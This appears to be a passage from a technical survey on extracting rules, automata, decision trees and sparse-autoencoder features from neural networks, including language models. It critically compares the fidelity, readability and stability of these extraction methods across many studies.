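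At first there is only one region. A program explores both automata in parallel until the same region corresponds to two different states of the L* automaton. There must then be a string on which the two automata disagree, and running it through the network shows which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the other automaton is wrong, the region is too coarse, so the program splits it and starts again.

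The states and transitions of the final automaton still come from the network's answers. The hidden states only help find informative strings, but this search requires access to the activations.

Weiss and colleagues compared the new search with random strings as the equivalence test, using two networks they had trained to recognize balanced parentheses among other letters. With random strings, the extracted automata handled parentheses only to a depth of 2 or 3 and matched the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. With the new search, both automata handled a depth of 8 and matched the networks on 99.98%. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses, so they rarely reveal that an automaton fails on deep nesting.

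From nine networks trained on random ten-state automata, the method extracted eight automata with 10 or 11 states and one with 155. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on an average of at least 99.8% of strings, even when the strings were 1,000 letters long. An older method, which divides the range of every activation into equal intervals in advance, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks.

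The counterexamples can be more useful than the automaton. Another network had learned to recognize simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The random sampler found no such error in 400 seconds.

However, L* did not produce a readable automaton for the email network. After about three minutes it had proposed one with 134 states, whose answers on the training strings were close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The search can also stop too early, because the two automata it compares can agree without either matching the network. In one experiment it accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

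### Transformers and language models

A transformer has no hidden state that it passes from letter to letter, so the method for recurrent networks does not carry over directly. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with a machine that has such a state, then applies an extended version of L* to that machine. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the resulting automaton describes the intermediate machine, not the transformer. This seems right, because each approximation can introduce errors, and comparing the automaton with the intermediate machine reveals only those from the second.

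Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, avoid the problem by using only accept-or-reject answers. They answer the i-th equivalence query by testing

n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

random inputs. The probability of ever accepting a surrogate that is wrong on more than a share ε of the sampled distribution is then at most δ. The sample grows with i because every new attempt is another chance to accept a wrong surrogate. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first check takes 369 inputs and the tenth takes 993.

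Da Silva and Yovine's surrogates can describe brackets nested to any depth, which a finite automaton can't do. The method they build on never queries the network on unbalanced strings and records them as rejected. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, this produced an automaton with 2 states. When da Silva and Yovine also queried the network on unbalanced strings, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states. The grammars from the two versions agreed on balanced strings in every test, so a fidelity check using only those strings would not have shown that the 2-state automaton was incomplete.

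These transformers are far from general language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that text-generating transformers can be reduced to weighted automata, which assign probabilities to strings, but it does not test this on a real model. It describes large vocabularies as a fundamental barrier.

Trees are more practical for language models that do one narrow job. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a language model reads reports from a running system, diagnoses faults and chooses a way to recover. A tree gradually takes over the cases it can handle. Each rule starts short and gains a condition only when the model's answer contradicts it. The system follows a rule only after the model's answers have confirmed it in more than one episode, and sends all other reports to the model. The tests in the tree use the thresholds from the model's prompt, so they are easy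 to read. The tree learns only from reports that arrive, so it has no tested rules for situations that haven't occurred.

Random variation in a language model's answers complicates both methods. L* is especially sensitive to it, because a single wrong table entry can add a spurious state to the automaton. Fidelity also has to be judged against a different standard. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a surrogate's agreement with a language-model agent to the agent's agreement with itself. The researchers measured this self-agreement by giving the agent the information from each of 1,998 situations another 20 times.

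A surrogate can agree with a model more often than the model agrees with itself, though. If a model approves a certain application 70% of the time, two of its decisions on that application agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A surrogate that always approves it leaves out the model's uncertainty and so agrees with 70% of the model's decisions.

### Surrogates that meet new inputs

When a surrogate controls a system, each of its actions affects the inputs it receives next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to a network that applies a force to a physical system. On recorded states, the tree's forces closely matched the network's. But when the tree controlled the system, it switched rapidly between opposite forces, whereas the network's control was smooth. One remedy is to let the tree control the system, record the states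 it reaches, and have the network label those as well.

The recorded data can also distort the description. The small tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the pole-balancing controller treats left and right differently. In an animation, they saw that the cart starts by moving left, so the data contained few cases of it moving right. The asymmetry may therefore reflect where the cart has been rather than a bias in the controller.

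### Trees that are too large or keep changing

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that steer simulated drones. They used 100,000 recorded decisions and reached a fidelity of 97.9%, but each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. That is too many tests for a person to read as a whole, although a reader can still follow the path that led to a single decision.

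A program can still use such a tree. Farooq and Iqbal translated theirs into the input language of a model checker, software that calculates the probability of events such as a collision. The calculated risk of collision was 0.3%, below their limit of 1%. This result applies to the trees and a simplified model of the neighbouring drones, so they also simulated the original networks, and the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

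Much smaller surrogates are possible for simpler tasks. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) extracts 14 rules from a network that classifies breast tumours. The network is 94% accurate and the rules are 89% accurate. The paper defines fidelity but doesn't report it. Because there are only two possible answers, the accuracies imply that fidelity is between 83% and 95%, but they can't narrow it further. Removing all but four rules raised their accuracy to 92%, but didn't necessarily make them agree with the network more often.

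Small trees can be unstable. In the three-input unit, the variables a, b and c are interchangeable, so each is an equally good first test. Either of the other two can then come next in each branch, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 different six-leaf trees, all with 100% fidelity. With a random sample of inputs, the tree the algorithm returns depends on chance, and a reader might conclude that the variable at the top is the most important. An M-of-N test avoids the problem here because it treats the three variables alike.

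More queries help when one test is slightly better than the others. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their tree converges to the one the same step-by-step procedure would build if it knew all the probabilities exactly. The proof assumes that this ideal tree is well defined, which rules out ties. It establishes stability but not fidelity, since even the ideal tree may differ from the network.

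In one test, a model had to predict whether cancer would return within 24 months, and they deliberately included the time until it returned among the inputs. This variable appeared in all ten trees they extracted from different divisions of the data, but at the top of only six. A condition's presence in every tree is therefore better evidence than its position in any one of them. Some differences between trees are also informative. When they trained neural networks to identify wines, "chlorides" appeared almost only in the trees of networks that performed badly.

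### Inputs that mean nothing to a reader

A small, stable tree is still useless if its tests are meaningless. A test such as "pixel 2,017 is brighter than 0.4" explains nothing about a photograph, and a slight movement of the camera changes its result. Tests on the token at a given position have a similar problem, because one extra word shifts every token after it.

The choice of variables affects fidelity as well as readability. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had a fidelity of 78.2% when given the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes. They reached 97.9% only with variables that Farooq and Iqbal had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. A few of these variables describe the network's attention weights, so this surrogate relies on the network's internals as well as its outputs.

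Concept-based surrogates replace raw inputs with properties that people have names for. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) build them in two steps. They first train small classifiers on the network's hidden-layer activations to recognize concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, using a limited number of images with concept labels. They then fit a decision tree or another simple model that predicts the network's answer from these concepts. The first step uses activations, so only the second is output-based.

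The method worked almost perfectly for two networks that classify computer-drawn shapes, with fidelities of 100% and 99.3%. For a network that identifies 200 species of birds, 112 concepts gave a fidelity of only 74.4%. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network relies on information outside these concepts. Mistakes in recognizing the concepts could also explain the low fidelity, because at least four concepts were wrong in a quarter of the test images. A separate network trained to recognize the concepts did only slightly better, with 77.5%, but it also made many such mistakes.

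Someone without access to the activations can have people label the concepts in each image, then fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answers from those labels. The tree is readable, but the network may not use those concepts. The tree might identify ducks by their webbed feet while the network responds to the water in the background, and on ordinary photographs both explanations could match the network's answers equally well. Photographs of ducks on grass would help to distinguish the two explanations.

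## Deriving rules from weights and hidden units

A tree extracted from a network's answers alone can match those answers by testing for webbed feet, even if the network responds to water. Someone with the weights can start from what each unit computes. The three-input unit fires when 1.9a + 2.1b + 2.0c exceeds 3. Its largest weight, 2.1, can't reach 3 alone, but its two smallest, 1.9 and 2.0, add up to 3.9, so the rule is "at least 2 of a, b and c". The weights also show that the rule would stay the same for any threshold between 2.1 and 3.9.

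### Searching for inputs that switch a unit on

Many early decompositional methods automate this reasoning with a subset search, which treats every unit as either on or off. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a simple version that tests single inputs, then pairs, then groups of three, and writes a rule for every set that makes the unit fire. It then removes redundant rules. For the three-input unit, it rejects the single inputs and keeps three conjunctions: a and b, a and c, b and c.

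An input with a negative weight makes the unit harder to switch on. Suppose the unit has a fourth input d with a weight of −1.5. Any two of a, b and c now switch the unit on only if d is off, but all three switch it on even if d is on. This gives four conjunctions, or the single rule "at least 3 of a, b, c and not-d".

The search quickly becomes impractical, because n binary inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. For a unit with 128 inputs, that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Limiting rules to at most three conditions leaves only about 350,000 sets, but the search then misses every longer rule. Other methods consider only combinations that occur in the data, or use genetic algorithms to look for good ones.

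### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik published a faster method in 1993. It makes similar weights equal, so that only the number of active inputs matters:

1. Sort the weights of each unit into groups of similar size.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Delete groups that have no significant effect on whether the unit fires.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, to make up for some of the changes.
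5. Use each unit's new bias as the threshold, and write a rule that counts the active inputs in the remaining groups.

In the three-input unit, all the weights fall into one group with an average of 2.0. No weights need to be deleted, and the bias can stay at −3. If k inputs are on, the unit fires when 2k > 3, so at least two inputs must be on.

The third step applies if the unit has two more inputs, with weights of 0.2 and −0.1. The weighted sum is then at most 2.3 with one main input active and at least 3.8 with two. The small inputs never change the outcome, so the method can delete them. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) puts the complexity of the M-of-N method at roughly cubic, compared with exponential for the subset search.

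Averaging weights can change which inputs make a unit fire. With weights of 2.6, 1.6 and 1.8 on inputs a, b and c and a bias of −3.5, a unit fires for a and b (whose weights sum to 4.2) and for a and c (4.4), but not for b and c (3.4). If the method puts all three weights into one group, each becomes 2.0 and any two inputs make the unit fire. Retraining the bias can't restore the difference between a and the other inputs. The rules describe the modified network exactly, so a fidelity test has to compare them with the original network.

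### How the choice of language affects size

The M-of-N rule "at least 2 of a, b and c" takes three conjunctions to write out. "At least 10 of 20" takes 184,756, each with ten conditions, and no shorter list of conjunctions is possible because every group of ten is just enough to make the rule true. Most people can understand the M-of-N form immediately, but the list is too long to read.

Whether a rule is readable therefore depends on the language it is written in, even though the logical content is the same. M-of-N rules suit units with similar weights. They don't help with the uneven unit above, for which "a and (b or c)" is better. A paper may report fewer rules than others because it uses a richer language.

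### Combining rules across layers

To chain its rules together, a decompositional method replaces each hidden unit with that unit's own rule, which can make the description much longer.

Suppose an output unit needs at least two of three hidden units, and each hidden unit needs at least two of its own three inputs. Four M-of-N rules describe this network. Describing it with conjunctions of inputs takes 27, because there are three pairs of hidden units and each unit in a pair can be switched on by any of three pairs of inputs. Adding layers of the same kind increases the number of conjunctions to 2,187 and then 14,348,907, while the number of M-of-N rules grows only to 13 and then 40. However, these 40 rules are readable only if the hidden units they mention represent something meaningful.

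Substitution can also produce wrong rules when a unit's activation can fall between 0 and 1. Many older networks use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a sigmoid, the three-input unit has an activation of 0.71 to 0.75 when two inputs are on and 0.95 when all three are. Suppose the next unit fires when five times this activation exceeds 4. It then fires only if a, b and c are all on. A method that rounds 0.71 up to 1 would produce a rule that any two inputs are enough, which is wrong for three of the eight possible input combinations.

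### Exact rules for ReLU networks

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The activation has no upper limit, so rounding it to 0 or 1 loses even more information. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) keeps the actual value. For each unit, it lists conditions on the network's inputs and gives a linear formula for the unit's activation under each condition.

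They illustrate this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let s be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. In simplified form, the two hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(3r + s − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(r + s − 1)

and the network answers "ripe" when h₁ + h₂ − 1 > 0.

| Tomato | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
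| Red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |

The extracted rule is "red and not small". It is exact, because the algorithm never rounds an activation.

Combining the lists of several units could take a lot of computation, since six units with 100 conditions each allow 100⁶ combinations. Lal and Mithal avoid this by listing the variables in the same order in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and sorting the lists brings such pairs together.

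They tested the algorithm on four networks, each with two hidden layers of 6 and 3 units. All the inputs were categories, and numerical variables such as age had been divided into three ranges. The rules in the table cover only the positive answer, such as "income above $50,000":

| Task | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules that apply to training data | Fidelity of these rules | Their fidelity on the network's errors |
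|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car quality | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have 100% fidelity, but the one for income is far too long to read. It is about seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 different positive training examples. Some of this length comes from the fixed order of the variables. A rule that depended only on the last income variable would have to be repeated for each of the 54,432 combinations of the other eight.

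Lal and Mithal conclude that shortening the lists is safe, but their figures support this only for typical inputs. On inputs that the nursery and car networks got wrong, the shortened lists matched the networks' outputs only about half the time. These figures rest on few cases (judging by the percentages, the car network made about 13 errors), but mistakes matter most to someone debugging a network.

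We can also convert any ReLU network into an exactly equivalent decision tree. For any fixed set of active units, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The tree can therefore test whether each unit is active, layer by layer, until it reaches a leaf that holds a linear formula. With h hidden units, the tree has at most 2ʰ leaves, which is 512 for 9 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Many combinations of active units may be impossible, so the tree can be much smaller. The conversion is exact only for ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions, not for the sigmoid.

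The income network has nine hidden units, so its tree needs at most 512 leaves, but its rule list has 12,802 entries. The sizes again differ because each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, while each condition in the list names a single value, such as "born in the US". A short tree of weighted sums may be no easier to read than the network's weights.

### Why no fast method is known for every network

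Even checking a finished rule can be hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample can be verified quickly, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every network. The result covers tests on single variables, weighted sums and M-of-N rules. It also holds for networks that consist only of switches with weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1.

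The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, and the network's output reaches 1 if its input solves the puzzle and stays below 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. No known algorithm can quickly decide, for all such puzzles, whether a solution exists.

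Finding the shortest exact description of the same network is at least as hard as solving the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the shortest description of when the output is 1 is "never". A fast method that always found the shortest description would therefore solve every such puzzle.

These are worst-case results, so particular networks may be easy. They also concern exact statements about all inputs, and a random sample can still estimate fidelity with little computation. Some rules are easy to prove from ranges of values, as Thrun's Validity-Interval Analysis algorithm does. For example, if a and b are both on and c is anywhere between 0 and 1, the weighted sum of the three-input unit, including its bias, lies between 1.0 and 3.0, so the unit must fire and there is no need to test individual values of c.

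### Training a network so that it yields rules

People who train the network themselves can make extraction easier. They can penalize large weights so that many shrink towards zero, then remove the units and connections that contribute little. They can also use units that correspond to logical operations. In Łukasiewicz logic, statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and one form of "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1). A ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes this value.

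*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses this correspondence to read a formula directly from a specially trained network. The formula is equivalent to the network if all the units meet a certain condition. Otherwise, the method approximates the units that don't and measures the difference. *NN2Rules* is a counterexample to the paper's claim that extraction after ordinary training always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", since its full lists match ordinary ReLU networks on every input. The advantage of special training is more likely to be shorter formulas.

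*Bern2Edge* (2026) reports such a gain for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. On MAGIC, a dataset of simulated telescope signals, it extracts 24 to 46 rules with an accuracy of 82.9% to 84.2%. None of this helps an auditor examining a network that someone else has already trained.

### Which layers of a deep network have usable rules

Most of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Shallow networks remain common in recent tests. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for rules extracted from a 96.3% accurate network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. These accuracies imply a fidelity between 90.3% and 97.7%.

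Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, investigated how far M-of-N rules can describe deeper networks. A convolutional network processes images with filters, each of which applies the same weights to many small patches. Because activations are continuous, their method first chooses a threshold for each unit. It picks the value that tells it most about the network's answer, and counts the unit as on when its activation is above that value. It then chooses thresholds for the unit's inputs in a similar way and looks for the rule R with the smallest loss

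L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

E(R) is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, and C(R) measures complexity. A larger β favours simpler rules. If a unit has n inputs, the complexity of "at least M of N" is

C(R) = log(M × number of ways to choose M from N) / log(largest such value for n inputs)

This formula measures the length of the rule when written as a list of conjunctions. For a unit with three inputs, "at least 2 of 3" therefore gets the maximum score of 1, although it is easy to read.

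To keep the search short, the method sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only rules about the first N of them. For 128 inputs, this leaves about 8,000 rules. These always include the best rule if all combinations of inputs can occur, but may not if some inputs are strongly correlated. On three small networks, the rules were about 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate than those from CORELS, a slower method that finds optimal rules. CORELS ran out of memory on one of the networks.

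For one first-layer unit in a network that recognizes clothing, the method found three rules as β increased: "at least 5 of 13", "at least 3 of 4", and a single condition. The unit has 25 inputs, so the first two rules have complexities of 0.49 and 0.14. The paper gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are probably fractions, meaning 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. The same mistake seems to occur elsewhere in the paper, where the text gives a final-layer error of "0.013%" but a table gives an accuracy of 98.7% for similar rules.

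The main experiment used three networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each has two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a final softmax layer. One uses ReLU in the convolutional layers and another uses tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The third network's first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, by reconstructing images without using their labels.

In the first two layers, rules for the tanh network could be much simpler than those for the ReLU network without a large increase in error. The tanh network's second-layer rules still had an error of 6.6% at a complexity of 0.18. The third layer was harder to describe in both networks, and more complex rules didn't solve the problem. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs each matter too little to appear in a rule but together have a large effect.

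Only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate:

| Final layer of a network trained on | Accuracy, no penalty (β = 0) | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.70 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the network. The baseline is high because each rule concerns only one class. A rule for the digit 7 that is false for every input would still agree with the network about 90% of the time.

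The autoencoder may be an exception. The paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the networks in which rules describe the final layer well, but the results section reports that no accurate rules of any complexity existed for that layer.

The final-layer rules also behave differently from the network on unusual inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested 1,000 adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network. The digit network got all of them wrong, but the most complex rules classified 376 correctly, which the researchers present as a possible defence against such attacks. However, someone using the rules to understand the network would mispredict its output in at least 37.6% of these cases.

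These errors are for one layer at a time, with inputs from the actual network. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019), an earlier thesis on the same approach, warns that errors accumulate when the inputs come from the rules for the layer below. If each of 13 conditions is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, all 13 are right 51% of the time. An M-of-N rule can tolerate some of these mistakes, but not when the number of true conditions is close to its threshold.

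### Rules from one chosen layer

NeuroLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, avoids this accumulation by working with a single layer and never substituting rules from one layer to the next. For each class, it looks for units that are more active on members of that class than on other inputs. It measures how well a threshold t separates the two groups by

purity(t) = share of members with activation ≥ t + share of non-members with activation < t

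A purity of 2 is perfect, and a purity of 1 means that using the unit is no better than ignoring it. The method turns the units with the highest purity into conditions such as "unit 17 is above its threshold". It records which combinations of these conditions occur among members of the class and uses a decision tree to reduce them to a shorter list of conjunctions. A separate step, called grounding, describes each condition in terms of the original inputs.

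Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, two earlier methods that extract rules from hidden layers, on four small tasks. For NeuroLogic, they used the last hidden layer:

| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity, conjunctions | CGXPLAIN: fidelity, conjunctions | NeuroLogic: fidelity, conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial data) | 91.4%, 87.0 | 92.4%, 3.6 | 90.3%, 10.8 |
| Hormone receptors in breast cancer | 94.7%, 48.3 | 94.7%, 5.9 | 92.7%, 5.8 |
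| Type of breast cancer | 89.4%, 30.0 | 89.1%, 5.2 | 92.0%, 3.6 |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 392.2 | 91.5%, 7.4 | 90.8%, 6.0 |

NeuroLogic is faster than the other two and usually produces the shortest lists, but CGXPLAIN has the same or higher fidelity on three of the four tasks. The result for the type of breast cancer needs particular caution because only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type. NeuroLogic's rules are right 90.7% of the time, which is slightly less than the 91.3% achieved by always naming the common type.

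The method can also handle a small transformer. DistilBERT has six layers and about 66 million parameters, and the version that Geng and colleagues used classifies tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad with an accuracy of 80.59%. They extracted a separate set of rules from each layer:

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Conjunctions for all four emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
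| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The rules from layer 6 have almost the same accuracy as the model, but their fidelity could still be anywhere between 61% and nearly 100%. As in the convolutional networks, the rules work best just before the output, after the model has done most of its computation.

The 114 conjunctions are conditions on hidden units. To relate them to words, Geng and colleagues masked words and observed which conditions changed. In the first two layers, the top rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "of". In layer 6, it depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". The word-based rules recognized sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing emotion dictionary. F1 and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the low score suggests that converting the rules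 to words loses much of what the hidden units contribute.

An earlier version of NeuroLogic shows a similar loss for images. It needed an average of 1,636.5 conjunctions per digit for a network with four layers of 256 units that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had a test accuracy of 97.6%, and the rules reached 89.4%. When Geng and colleagues also replaced the conditions on hidden units with patterns of pixels, the rules' accuracy fell to 83.4%.

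They also applied this version to ResNet50, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used only the units that feed into its output layer. The rules averaged 236 conjunctions per class and were 71.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the network. They named certain units by looking at the parts of images that activated them, which gave the rule "nose, ears and legs → English Springer". This rule covers all 892 examples of the breed, but taken literally it would cover most other dogs too, so the units evidently respond to something more specific than their names.

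Such names can also be unstable. Geng and colleagues first describe unit 1196 as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck (such as the road and nearby buildings), and later to the body of the truck. El Mekkaoui and colleagues see a general problem with decompositional methods, which rely on the assumption that each hidden unit stands for a meaningful concept. A concept is often spread over many units, and because of superposition a single unit can help represent several concepts. A rule about unit 1196 can therefore be accurate even though no single word describes what the unit responds to.

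## Finding symbols in a language model's activations

A rule about hidden unit 1196 is useful only if the unit stands for something a person can name. Single units in language models rarely do, so researchers look for meaning in directions, which are patterns of activation across many units.

### Three features in two units

Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has units. Suppose a layer with only two units has to record whether a text is about baking, chess or tax law. With one unit per topic, it could record only two of them. The network can instead give each topic a direction in the plane formed by the two activations, with an angle of 120° between any two directions:

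baking = (1, 0), chess = (−0.5, 0.87), tax law = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text covers several topics, the model adds their vectors. To read a topic from the activations (x, y), later layers can multiply each activation by the matching number in the topic's vector and add the products. For chess, this gives −0.5x + 0.87y.

| Topics in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Baking reading | Chess reading | Tax law reading |
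|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baking | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Baking and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a reading above 0.25 counts as "present", every row except the last is correct. In the last row the three vectors cancel out, so a text about all three topics produces the same activations as a text about none of them. Superposition works well only if few features are active at the same time, which is usually the case for topics because most topics are absent from most texts.

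Neither unit has a clear meaning on its own. An activation of −0.5 in unit 1 can come from chess or tax law. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call such units polysemantic in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. A layer with thousands of units has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so its features interfere less than the three in this example.

### Probes for a chosen concept

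The simplest way to find a direction is to choose the concept first and train a probe for it, as Gekhman and colleagues did for correct answers. From a layer's activations h, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The analyst labels texts with and without the concept, runs them through the model, and trains w and b on the resulting activations. The model itself stays unchanged. For chess in the two-unit layer, w = (−0.5, 0.87) and b = −0.25 would give the same threshold as above.

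A linear probe can fit its training labels without finding anything meaningful. With 4,000 activations per text and only 500 labelled texts, it can usually fit even random labels, so its accuracy has to be measured on texts it wasn't trained on.

Even good accuracy on new texts may only show that the probe has memorized words. Suppose a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy. It might have learned one word at a time that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. To test for this with a control task, the analyst assigns each word to one of two groups by coin toss, then trains the same kind of probe to predict the group. This second probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's group. The 95% for nouns and verbs is weak evidence that the model represents grammar if the second probe reaches 93%, and much stronger evidence if it reaches only 60%.

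Sawant and Krejčí also point out that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it to produce its output. For example, a probe may recover a text's length from the activations even if the model's answer does not depend on it. Like fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge, probes can also find only what somebody thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without labels. It is a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f with one number for each candidate feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions, weighted by these numbers:

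f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The number of candidate features is called the dictionary size, and it is usually much larger than the number of activations in x. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so that only a few are active for each token. A larger λ means fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Training keeps every direction in the decoder at length 1, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the values of f tiny and the directions very long. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values of f.

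The result is a numbered list of features without names. To name a feature, a program collects texts in which it is active, and a language model describes what they have in common. A model then reads the description along with other texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature, so guessing would be right about half the time. The descriptions' scores averaged 0.72, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. One of the best descriptions, of a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", scored 0.94.

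### Features that change from run to run

If an autoencoder discovered the features that a model uses, training it twice should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights.

The researchers paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. (They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A value of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°.)

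Only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above were more stable than TopK ones.

Some of the missing features are meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the other autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

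Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, reply that the unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature of one run reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model, layer and dictionary size were all different.

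Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction. Removing stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often.

The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11.3% of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

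Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. For example, earlier work found that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well, so two autoencoders may learn different pairs. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one run recognized those in another run almost as well, which supports their suggestion.

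This reply is more reassuring if the goal is a good reconstruction than if the goal is to find symbols, because a region has no single name. The shared region is also large, with the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

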